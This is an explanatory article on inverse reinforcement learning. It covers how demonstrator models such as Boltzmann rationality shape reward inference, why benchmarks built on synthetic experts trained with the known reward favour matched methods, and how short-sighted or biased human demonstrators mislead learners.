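# Trained agents and real people as demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning experiments

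## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the reward function behind a record of behaviour. The reward function scores how good each situation or action is for the person or program that produced the record, called the demonstrator. IRL suits tasks that people perform easily but cannot write down as a formula. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims without giving them explicit weights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe inferring rewards from human behaviour as central to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

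A driver who takes a slow road may like the road or may have made a mistake, and the record of the trip looks the same either way. An IRL method therefore has to assume some rule that links the demonstrator's rewards to their actions. The earliest methods assumed a perfect demonstrator, while most later ones allow for random mistakes. These assumptions often fail for people, but they hold or nearly hold in most experiments because the demonstrations come from a synthetic expert, a program that the experimenter has computed or trained to do well on a known reward.

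### The problem

Take a commuter driving to work. Her *state* is the junction she has reached, and her *action* is the road she takes out of it. Her *policy* is the rule by which she chooses, which gives a probability to each road at each junction. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, here minus the minutes that the road costs her. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off: with γ at 0.9, a minute lost three junctions from now counts as 0.73 of a minute. Her *return* is the discounted sum over the whole trip:

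G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Q(s, a) is the return the demonstrator can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward from her behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". It covered the case in which the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy and the more realistic case in which it has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. In both cases, many rewards fit the behavior. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms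 the alternatives by as much as possible.

That rules out the empty answers but still doesn't identify a single correct reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Doubling every reward never changes which policy is best, so it doesn't matter whether the method found the reward or its double. Other differences do change the best policy, but they may do so only in states the demonstrator never visited. If the commuter never goes near the bridge, her trips don't show what she would do there.

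### From perfect to noisily perfect

Assuming that the demonstrator is exactly optimal makes the inferred reward sensitive to a single inconsistent choice. If the commuter takes the fast road on most days and the slow one once, both choices are optimal only under rewards that value the two roads equally. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a related problem with methods that look for a reward under which the demonstrations are clearly better than any alternative. When the demonstrated behaviour is imperfect, there is often no such reward.

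The usual repair is to let the demonstrator err, and to make bad errors rarer than mild ones. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, beta:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)), where the sum is over all actions a′ available in s.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better action. Suppose a commuter chooses between two roads that differ in value by one unit. At β = 0 she is equally likely to take either road. At β = 1 she takes the better road 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. As β grows without limit, the formula approaches exact optimality. Only the product of β and Q affects her choices, so a careless driver with strong preferences and a careful one with weak preferences can behave identically. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating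 Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) uses this fact in its derivation and folds β into the reward weights.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) brought the formula into IRL with two explicit conditions. First, the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and is not, for instance, exploring. Second, the demonstrator's policy stays fixed over time and does not change in response to earlier actions or observations. A finished computer program can easily meet both conditions.

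In maximum-entropy IRL, Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole routes. Among all the probability distributions over routes that reproduce the demonstrator's average mix of road features (miles of motorway, number of left turns and so on), they chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. When each action has only one possible outcome, that distribution makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The route model gives each route a probability of one third, whereas the per-action formula splits the probability evenly at the first fork, giving the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each.

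The two pictures come together once Q includes a bonus for keeping options open. In Gleave and Toyer's account the demonstrator maximises return plus a reward for randomising, and the resulting policy is

P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)), where V_soft(s) = log Σ exp Q_soft(s, a′).

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and a "soft" value in place of the ordinary one. At the fork, the soft value of the road that leads to two good routes is higher by log 2, so that road gets two thirds of the trips and each route gets one third. Under this model, any set of demonstrations, however clumsy, has a nonzero probability, and the method treats every departure from the best action as a random mistake.

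The route formula can go wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Gleave and Toyer imagine a safe path that always leads to a reward of 1, and a shortcut that leads there half the time and otherwise to a loss of 100. If one multiplies the formula by the probability of each outcome, the lucky shortcut can come out as the more likely choice, as though the demonstrator could choose to be lucky at a small penalty. The later version of the method, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, corrects this by randomising only over what the demonstrator controls.

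With a demonstrator model in place, estimating the reward becomes ordinary statistics. Write the reward as a function with adjustable weights θ. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of weights under which the recorded actions were most probable:

θ̂ = the θ that maximises Σ log P(aₜ | sₜ; θ), summed over every recorded step t.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm computes the behaviour that its current weights imply, compares the feature totals with those in the demonstrations, and raises the weight of each feature that has a higher total in the demonstrations. It repeats this until the totals match. At a single junction, if the commuter takes the main road on eight mornings out of ten and β is 1, the estimated gap in value is log(8/2), or about 1.39 units in favour of the main road. The estimate would be the same if she took the main road because she mistakenly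 believed it was quicker.

### Imitation with and without a reward

Adversarial imitation developed directly from maximum-entropy IRL. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that running IRL, then ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward it finds, produces a policy that reaches each state and takes each action there about as often as the demonstrator does. A policy can therefore be trained to match these frequencies directly, without recovering a reward. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The policy then takes a reinforcement-learning step towards pairs that the discriminator labels as the demonstrator's. These two steps alternate until the discriminator can no longer tell the two sets of pairs apart. Because the policy is trained to match the demonstrator's behaviour, it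 also copies the faults in that behaviour, as *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) points out.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), introduced in Fu, Luo and Levine's *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), keeps the contest between policy and discriminator but tries to recover a reusable reward from it. Its discriminator has the fixed form exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The term f equals g + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is the reward and h absorbs the part of the score that depends only on moving from one state s to the next, s′. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends on the state alone. Gleave and Toyer add that many of the key results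 hold only in deterministic environments. Fu, Luo and Levine reported that AIRL's rewards still worked after they altered the environment. AIRL still assumes the noisily optimal demonstrator of maximum-entropy IRL.

Behavioural cloning (BC) infers no reward and needs no theory of what the demonstrator wanted. It uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Its known weakness is that errors compound, because a small error takes the policy into a state that the demonstrations never covered, where it errs again. In Ho and Ermon's tests, BC never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance on a simulated humanoid, while adversarial imitation matched the expert. On a simple reaching task, however, BC needed fewer demonstrations than adversarial imitation.

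### Three ways to make a synthetic expert

In a small world with known rules, such as a grid of a few dozen squares, an exact planner can compute Q for every state and action and take the best action in each state, so its demonstrations are optimal in exactly Ng and Russell's sense.

An experimenter who wants a demonstrator that makes mistakes can take the same Q values, fix a beta, and draw each action from the Boltzmann formula. The demonstrator's errors then follow the noisily optimal model.

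Exact planning is infeasible for larger tasks, so the expert is usually a deep reinforcement-learning agent, a neural network trained by trial and error on the benchmark's reward. Ho and Ermon, for example, used nine control tasks, each with a true cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) defined in OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. For each task, they trained an expert on that cost with a standard algorithm and recorded its behavior.

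Ramachandran and Amir used one agent whose learning they stopped a little before it reached the optimal policy, and another that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The second agent was only slightly short-sighted, because they set its range just below the full length of the task. However the agent is produced, its behaviour comes from the same reward that later serves as the correct answer, and this favours methods that assume such a demonstrator.

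### How people differ

People depart from these models in at least four ways, and the commuter can supply an example of each.

A driver misses her exit because a song came on, and takes it correctly the next day. This is random noise, the one departure from optimal behavior that the Boltzmann formula was made for. The formula describes even this case only loosely, because it makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much rarer than mistakes that lose little, and a distracted driver may miss an important exit as easily as a trivial one.

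A demonstrator may drive round a lake by the north shore on some days and by the south shore on others. This behaviour is multimodal, meaning that she handles the same situation in two distinct ways. A probability model can represent both routes, but a method that predicts a single average action would steer between them and into the lake.

Suppose a level crossing delays someone on Monday and she avoids it for the rest of the week. Her behaviour is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on what happened earlier as well as on where she is now. Ramachandran and Amir's second condition rules out such behaviour.

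Suppose a driver takes the road that is moving every morning, although she loses more time in the queue at its far end than she gains. She has a systematic bias, an error that recurs in the same direction, because she undervalues what comes later. More data does not help the learner, since a hundred such mornings only strengthen the evidence that she likes that road. Hong and colleagues list this kind of short-sightedness, undue optimism and the distortions described by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. Researchers can simulate several of these biases with formal models.

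A method is misspecified if demonstrators act at all differently from how it assumes they act. How much harm the misspecification does depends partly on what the experimenter measures.

### Return and reward recovery

Many experiments run the learned policy and add up the true reward it collects. This total, the policy's return, measures how well the policy performs the task. Reward recovery instead measures how close the inferred reward is to the true one. Ramachandran and Amir reported the two separately, on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Ho and Ermon reported only return, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

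A policy's high return is weak evidence that the learned reward is good. Abbeel and Ng noted that their own algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, even though its policy performs about as well as the expert. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, is a clearer example. Gleave and Toyer cite the finding that a constant positive reward for every moment before the episode ends is enough to produce competent-looking hopping, although that reward contains nothing about hopping.

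The difference matters once conditions change. Suppose one inferred reward penalizes left turns and another favors a street with a bakery. Both may reproduce the commuter's usual route exactly, but they predict different routes once the council closes that street. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward itself because people infer rewards to use them in new environments, and in some of those environments a small difference between rewards leads to a large loss.

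Testing whether a method has recovered a demonstrator's reward requires knowing the true reward, which may be unknown when the demonstrators are people. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, and scored their method by how well it predicted trips they had held back. The method's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the per-action Boltzmann model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. These scores measure imitation rather than reward recovery, because nobody knows the drivers' true reward. An experimenter can instead give people a game with a known score, but then has to assume that they were playing for that score.

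## Why an expert trained on the known reward favours the method under test

To measure reward recovery, an experimenter usually specifies a reward and computes a demonstrator from it. The test is circular because the experimenter uses a formula, such as the Boltzmann formula, to turn the reward into behaviour, and the learner inverts the same formula to recover the reward. If real people follow some other rule, the experiment cannot reveal this.

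Such a test should succeed, according to statistical theory. Suppose the demonstrator's choices come from a formula P(a | s; θ*), where θ* is the vector of true reward weights, and the learner fits the weights of that same formula by maximum likelihood. As demonstrations accumulate, the estimate converges to θ* or to another reward that implies the same behaviour. This holds for almost any formula, even one that doesn't describe how any real person chooses. The experiment can still test whether the program computes the estimate correctly and how many demonstrations it needs.

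If the choices come from a different rule, q, the estimate settles on the weights that minimise

The expression Σ q(a | s) · log [ q(a | s) / P(a | s; θ) ] is summed over actions and averaged over the states in the demonstrations.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly P predicts the demonstrator's choices. A learner can reduce it to zero and still have the wrong reward, as a small example shows.

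### A near goal and a far goal

A demonstrator can walk to a near goal, one step away and worth 1, or to a far goal, four steps away and worth R = 2. A reward that lies k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its worth. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two options have these values:

near: 0.95 × 1 = 0.950

far: 0.95⁴ × 2 = 0.8145 × 2 = 1.629

With only two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(far) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V_far − V_near))).

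The learner knows the distances and knows that the near goal is worth 1. It assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and a beta of 5, and it has to infer R. If the demonstrator picks the far goal in a fraction p of the trials, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

R̂ = (0.95 + log(p / (1 − p)) / 5) / 0.8145.

When a synthetic expert matches the learner's assumptions, each step of the inference reverses a step of the simulation. The gap in value is 0.679, and the simulation multiplies it by 5 to get 3.395, so the expert picks the far goal 97% of the time. The learner takes the log odds of those choices, 3.395, and divides by 5 to get 0.679. It then adds 0.95 and divides by 0.8145, which gives a reward of 2.00.

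If the demonstrator is noisier, with a beta of 2, and everything else stays the same, the log odds fall to 2 × 0.679 = 1.358, and the demonstrator picks the far goal 80% of the time. The learner still divides by 5, which gives 0.272, and infers R = (0.95 + 0.272) / 0.8145 = 1.50. This estimate is too low by a quarter of the true value because the learner interprets the extra noise as a weaker preference. The inferred reward is still higher for the far goal, though, so a policy trained on it would still go there.

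A short-sighted demonstrator chooses as reliably as the matching expert, with a beta of 5, but has a discount factor of 0.6. The discounted values are 0.6 for the near goal and 0.6⁴ × 2 = 0.259 for the far goal. The gap is −0.341 and the log odds are −1.704, so the demonstrator picks the far goal only 15% of the time. The learner infers R = (0.95 − 0.341) / 0.8145 = 0.75 for the far goal, which is less than the near goal's reward, although the demonstrator's actual reward for the far goal is twice that of the near one. A policy trained on the inferred reward would therefore go to the wrong goal.

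According to a general theorem cited in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice and has unlimited data finds the right set of best policies only if the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other. The noisy demonstrator meets this condition, taking the best action 80% of the time, but the short-sighted one takes it 15% of the time and does not meet it.

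Collecting more data narrows the learner's confidence interval around the wrong value of R. After 100 choices by the short-sighted demonstrator, the 95% interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.88, and after 10,000 choices it runs from 0.73 to 0.76. The error can't be seen from the fit, because the learner imitates the demonstrator perfectly despite recovering the reward poorly. With R at 0.75, the learner predicts a 15% chance of picking the far goal, which is exactly how often the demonstrator picks it.

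The mistake appears only when the layout changes. When both goals are one step away, the short-sighted demonstrator picks the more valuable one 95% of the time, because it requires no extra wait, but the learner predicts that it will do so 23% of the time.

Choices in the original layout are not enough to estimate both the discount factor and the reward, because a discount of 0.6 with R at 2 and a discount of 0.95 with R at 0.75 imply the same choices there. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, point out more generally that many pairs of reward and planning process can produce the same behaviour, so the learner has to assume something about planning. Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator plans over the whole task, while human foresight is limited. Choices at several distances would separate the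 two explanations here, but only if the learner considers that the demonstrator may be short-sighted.

The choice of expert can also decide which of two methods looks better. Consider a rival learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.6 and is otherwise identical:

| Demonstrator | Picks the far goal | R inferred, assuming discount 0.95 | R inferred, assuming discount 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.95, beta 5 | 97% | 2.00 | 9.87 |
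| Discount 0.95, beta 2 | 80% | 1.50 | 6.73 |
| Discount 0.6, beta 5 | 15% | 0.75 | 2.00 |

The rival method looks very poor on a benchmark where every expert has a discount factor of 0.95, but it would be the better method if the people it was meant for were short-sighted.

### When a wrong beta is harmless

The noisy demonstrator misled the learner about R because the learner held the near goal's reward at 1. Suppose instead that the learner infers both rewards, and that the demonstrator can also walk away for a reward of zero, which gives the learner a fixed point to measure each goal against. If the true beta is 2 and the learner assumes 5, it infers 0.4 for the near goal and 0.8 for the far one. These are two fifths of the true values, because only the product of beta and reward affects the choices. The inferred reward for the far goal is still twice that for the near one, and the best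 policy is unchanged.

Short-sightedness does not cancel out in this way. The same learner would infer 0.63 for the near goal and 0.32 for the far one, because short-sightedness shrinks a distant reward more than a near one. No single scaling factor turns those numbers back into 1 and 2.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) derive the rescaling for a setting in which the learner chooses the environments where the expert demonstrates. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and an inverse temperature serves as beta. If the learner assumes the wrong temperature, the demonstrations look like those of an expert whose rewards are all larger or smaller by the same factor.

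They then bound how much return is lost by a policy trained on the inferred reward when the expert departs from the learner's assumptions. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is proportional to the return that the expert itself loses by acting imperfectly, and it remains however many demonstrations there are. Even a wrong temperature contributes to this second part, because the size of the rewards relative to the randomness bonus determines how random the trained policy is.

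The proof covers fairly mild departures, because it requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. No such reward exists for the short-sighted demonstrator. To a learner that assumes a discount of 0.95, the far goal appears to be worth 0.32 when it is four steps away and 1.26 when it is one step away. The theorem therefore does not cover the error that reversed the ranking, and it gives no reason to think more data would help.

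### Demonstrators in recent papers

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran a particularly clear example of a matched test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their Bayesian method, QVIRL, returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. They tested it on 100 random grids of 64 squares, computing the exact Q values and drawing five short demonstrations per grid from the Boltzmann formula with a beta of 2. For a moon-landing game and a motorway simulator, they trained a deep reinforcement-learning agent and sampled its actions with betas of 3 and 5. For two Atari games, they sampled 20 demonstrations each from an already trained network. In every case they gave QVIRL the beta that had generated the demonstrations. On the grids, they also drew each square's reward from the same normal distribution that QVIRL used as its starting belief.

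One score measures reward recovery. For each square, QVIRL gives a range that should contain the true reward with 90% probability, and it did so in 90.1% of squares. The figure for AVRIL, an older method, was 52.1%. An exact Bayesian calculation would score about 90% here because its assumptions are true. The result is therefore good evidence that QVIRL's fast approximation is accurate, which is what the experiment was meant to test, but it doesn't measure how often the range would contain a person's reward.

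Bajgar and colleagues did test what happens when the learner assumes the wrong beta. They used four values, from almost random to almost optimal, and paired each demonstrator with each assumption. They measured imitation by the difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. But all sixteen combinations involve a Boltzmann demonstrator, so the test varies only the amount of error, not its form. This corresponds to moving between the first two rows of the table above.

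In the experiments by Villin and colleagues, the simulated experts are optimal for the true reward plus the randomness bonus, unlike the imperfect experts in their theorem, and the learner knows the temperature. They report both the error in the reward and the return lost in the worst environment. In random mazes, choosing the environments actively took 20 demonstrations to reach the same return as cycling through them with 100, which is a fair estimate of the saving for experts of this kind.

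In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to model how people neglect parts of a task while demonstrating it. For example, a person guiding a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The robot should detect this neglect and ask about it. Merker et al. represent attention by giving each feature of the task its own beta, and they treat a feature that varies widely between demonstrations as probably neglected.

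To decide how much variation counts as "wide", they simulated demonstrators for every possible combination of attended and neglected features, with 20 demonstrations per combination. Attended features had a beta of 80 in the robot-arm simulation and 50 in a simpler grid task, while neglected features had a beta of 0. In the main test, each simulated person gave ten demonstrations with one or two features at a beta of 0, then up to five corrective ones. They therefore calibrated and tested the detector on demonstrators who either attended to a feature or ignored it. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real people may give a feature less weight without ignoring it completely.

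The study also had twelve people guide a real robot arm, because simulation could not show whether users would know how to use the robot's explanation. The score was the true reward of the movements that the learned reward ranked highest. This is closer to measuring return than to comparing rewards directly. The score rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature it was unsure about. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot only showed its current behaviour.

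The gain also depended on the learner giving extra weight to the named feature. When the researchers applied that weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the explanation but did not test the detector on people.

Many experiments on larger tasks reuse experts from earlier work. They usually run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the learner controls bodies such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant". *BiCQL-ML* (2025) reuses Ho and Ermon's 2016 expert demonstrations for four of these bodies, gives the learner either one or ten demonstrations, and scores the result by return. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) samples its MuJoCo demonstrations from trained policies used by two earlier IRL methods,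 but uses a human dataset for one task, in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) takes 16 demonstrations per task from the code repository of one of those two methods, f-IRL (2020). It counts how many rounds of training the learner needs before it holds 90% of the expert's performance for five consecutive rounds.

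The circularity is weaker in MuJoCo, because a trained network does not follow the Boltzmann formula exactly and the experimenter does not give the learner the network's beta. The scoring is still circular, because the expert learned to collect the benchmark's reward and the experimenter uses that same reward to judge the learner's policy. A policy that closely copies the expert therefore scores well whatever reward the learner inferred, while one that closely copies a person would lose return by repeating the person's mistakes.

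These papers show that the practice is in current use, but there are too few of them to show how common it is. The stated aims of *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) include comparing methods and identifying milestones and shared shortcomings, but not counting how many papers use human demonstrations.

### The case for synthetic experts

The strongest reason to use a synthetic expert is that the experimenter knows the true reward. An inferred reward of 0.75 can be identified as an error because the true value was 2, but with a human demonstrator there may be no true value to compare it with. Synthetic demonstrations are also easy to collect in large numbers. Bajgar and colleagues recorded 1,000 for each of their two mid-sized environments, while the twelve people in the robot-arm study produced 216 in total, not counting practice. An experimenter can also change one property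 of a program, such as its beta, and hold everything else constant, which is impossible with a person.

A matched test can also expose a bad method. If a learner cannot recover rewards from demonstrators who behave exactly as it assumes, there is little reason to try it on people. AVRIL's 52.1%, for example, reveals a serious fault in its estimates of its own uncertainty, and finding that fault required no human data.

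Cognitive scientists use the same check and call it parameter recovery. They explain a participant's choices with a model that has a few adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate and an inverse temperature. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* gives the example of a virtual participant with a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 3. The researcher simulates that participant's choices, fits the model to them and checks that the fit returns roughly 0.2 and 3. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports a correlation of 0.948 between the true and recovered learning rates across 200 simulated datasets. The procedure is routine enough that *cpm*, a software library for computational psychiatry, includes tools for it.

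*A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* recommends the check as a test of self-consistency, "whether or not the model is reflective of reality". In cognitive modelling, the check usually accompanies an analysis of real participants, but the QVIRL experiments use only simulated demonstrators.

The self-concept study also tested model recovery. The researchers simulated data from each of several candidate models, and the fitting procedure identified the model that had produced the data in every case. This goes further than recovering parameters because it shows that the data can be used to distinguish between rival accounts of behaviour. The test would still not detect a short-sighted participant if none of the candidate models allowed for short-sightedness.

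Researchers in inverse problems, who infer hidden causes from physical measurements, call a matched test an "inverse crime". Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, defines this as using the same, or nearly the same, theory to create artificial data and to interpret them. The phrase comes from a textbook on wave scattering by Colton and Kress, who warned that such tests become trivial and said that the program generating the data should have no connection with the one inverting them.

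Wirgin thinks the warning goes too far. In his example, one has to infer a mirror's position from a reflected wave. Even with a perfect theory of reflection, a wave of a single frequency fits infinitely many positions, spaced at regular intervals. A second frequency can rule out the false ones. So the matched test shows that one measurement is not enough and suggests which measurement to add. IRL has benefited in the same way. Many rewards explain the same demonstrations even when the demonstrator model is exactly right, and Villin and colleagues choose new environments to rule some of them out, much as Wirgin adds a frequency to rule out false positions.

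*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on a technique that forms images of a body's interior from electrical measurements, treats matched tests as only a first step, in which failure points to a fault in the program. The researcher should then generate the data with an independent model. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that skipping this step leads to overconfident solutions. It adds that using a finer or coarser numerical grid is not enough, and that the noise and physical assumptions should differ too. By that standard, giving an IRL learner the wrong beta differs only slightly from the matched test, because the demonstrator's errors keep the form that the learner expects.

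Experiments that compare methods have a more specific defence. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that its training and test images arguably commit the inverse crime, since one process generated both. It argues that a different process might lower every score but should not change the ranking of the methods, and the ranking did hold when the researchers varied the amount of blur. The argument is reasonable when the competing methods depend on the artificial data in the same way, but in IRL they often don't. The two learners in the table swap ranks when the demonstrator becomes short-sighted, because they make different assumptions about patience.

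Experimenters can know the correct answer without making the test data match the method's assumptions. *AdjointFlow* (2026), which reconstructs objects from scattered waves, trained its method on data from one numerical scheme and tested it on measurements from cruder schemes that differed from the original data by up to 10%. An IRL experimenter can similarly give the simulated demonstrator a bias that the learner's formula leaves out.

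## Simulated demonstrators given human-like errors

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) programmed eight kinds of human-like error into simulated demonstrators with known true rewards. Real people show several biases at once, and asking them what their rewards are would not settle the question, since their answers may be biased too.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

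An exact planner works out what each state is worth by applying a rule called the Bellman update:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], where the sum is over the possible next states s′.

Here P is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V is the return that the planner expects from a state onwards. The planner starts from a guess, updates every state, and repeats until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues changed one part of the rule at a time, and gave each change a number that sets its strength:

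| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average weighted by exp(β · value) replaces the maximum over actions |
| Illusion of control | Pⁿ, rescaled to sum to 1, replaces P |
| Optimism or pessimism | P is multiplied by exp(ω · (r + γV)) and rescaled |
| Prospect bias | log(1 + r) replaces a gain, and −c · log(1 + \|r\|) replaces a loss |
| Extremal | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces the sum r + γV |
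| Myopic discount | γ is smaller than its true value |
| Myopic horizon | The planner stops after h updates |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V) / (1 + kV) replaces r + γV |

When n is 2, the demonstrator plans as though a move that succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise slips will succeed 94% of the time. The extremal demonstrator judges a trip by its best moment instead of its total reward, which imitates people's tendency to neglect how long an experience lasted.

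The first tests used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each. Three states carried rewards with four possible values each, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, knew the exact bias and its strength, and computed the probability of every candidate. The measure of reward recovery is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that considers all 64 candidates equally likely scores 4.16.

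### How a known bias can help

Seven of the eight biases, all except prospect bias, had at least one strength at which the learner recovered the reward better than it did from an optimal demonstrator. With 30 steps of behaviour, optimism at ω = 3.16 gave the best result, followed by illusion of control at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise at β = 10.

This comparison makes the biases look somewhat more helpful than they are, because it uses the best strength of each, and many other strengths made inference worse. The best value of n also produces the opposite of an illusion of control. The demonstrator treats an 80% chance of success as 53%, so it plans as if its actions hardly mattered.

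Optimal behaviour can reveal little about the reward because many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a slippery five-by-five grid that contains holes and two reward squares. In one layout, an optimal demonstrator always detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing, so a learner cannot infer the smaller reward from its route. A myopic demonstrator that plans five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth nothing. A learner that knows about the myopia can therefore infer the smaller reward from the route.

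They also prove that the advantage can be arbitrarily large. In the proof, one action earns a whole-number reward of at least 1 and the other earns nothing. An optimal demonstrator always takes the first action, whatever its reward. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β · reward)), which is different for every reward. But the proof assumes that the learner knows these probabilities exactly. With β at 1, a demonstrator errs about once in 22,000 choices when the reward is 10 and about once in 60,000 when it is 11, so telling the two apart in practice would take a very large number of recorded choices.

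A driving task gave the same result. A simulated driver merged between two cars while trying to hold a target speed, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Guessing evenly among the four gives a log loss of 1.386. The learner scored 0.690 with a driver that planned three steps ahead, 0.824 with five steps and 1.383 with seven, so it learned almost nothing from the seven-step driver. That driver merged in much the same way under all four weights, whereas the drivers that planned fewer steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough.

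A second inference method, which returns a single estimate of the reward, also did better with short-sighted drivers. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true weights, where 1 means they point in the same direction, was 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for the three planning horizons. The return from the inferred reward followed a different order, at 0.939, 0.981 and 0.856, so the most accurate reward estimate did not produce the best driving. Chan and colleagues started this method at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck, which makes the high similarities less impressive and the drop to 0.350 more striking.

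### What the wrong assumption costs

All those gains require the learner to know the bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a learner that always assumed Boltzmann noise with a beta of 10. The damage from this mismatch was much larger than any difference between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial beliefs.

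In the grid, for example, a demonstrator that plans at most four steps ahead walks to a low reward because the higher one is out of its range. A Boltzmann demonstrator would take that route only if the low reward were not much worse than the high one, so the learner infers that the two are close or that the low one is better. Log loss is high for such confident mistakes. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9, compared with 4.16 for spreading probability evenly, although a policy trained on its best guess might still perform tolerably.

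In many cases, a learner with an imperfect model of the demonstrator's bias still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This held when the model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and when it had the wrong kind of myopia (a low discount factor for a demonstrator with a short horizon, or the reverse).

Some errors concern which options the demonstrator considers. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

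In their simulations, the demonstrator chose the best route from one set while the learner assumed it was choosing from another. They measured how much return the learner lost compared with a learner that knew the right set. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, since the learner usually ended up with an equally good policy. The average loss was by far the largest when the demonstrator's set lacked the best route, which the learner assumed was available, and each set also contained routes that the other lacked.

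Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic error, in which the demonstrator considered only routes that end at the goal, as a person might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The demonstrator therefore had to cross lava. The learner assumed that it had rejected a route that avoided the lava, and inferred a badly wrong reward that reduced the return by 0.666.

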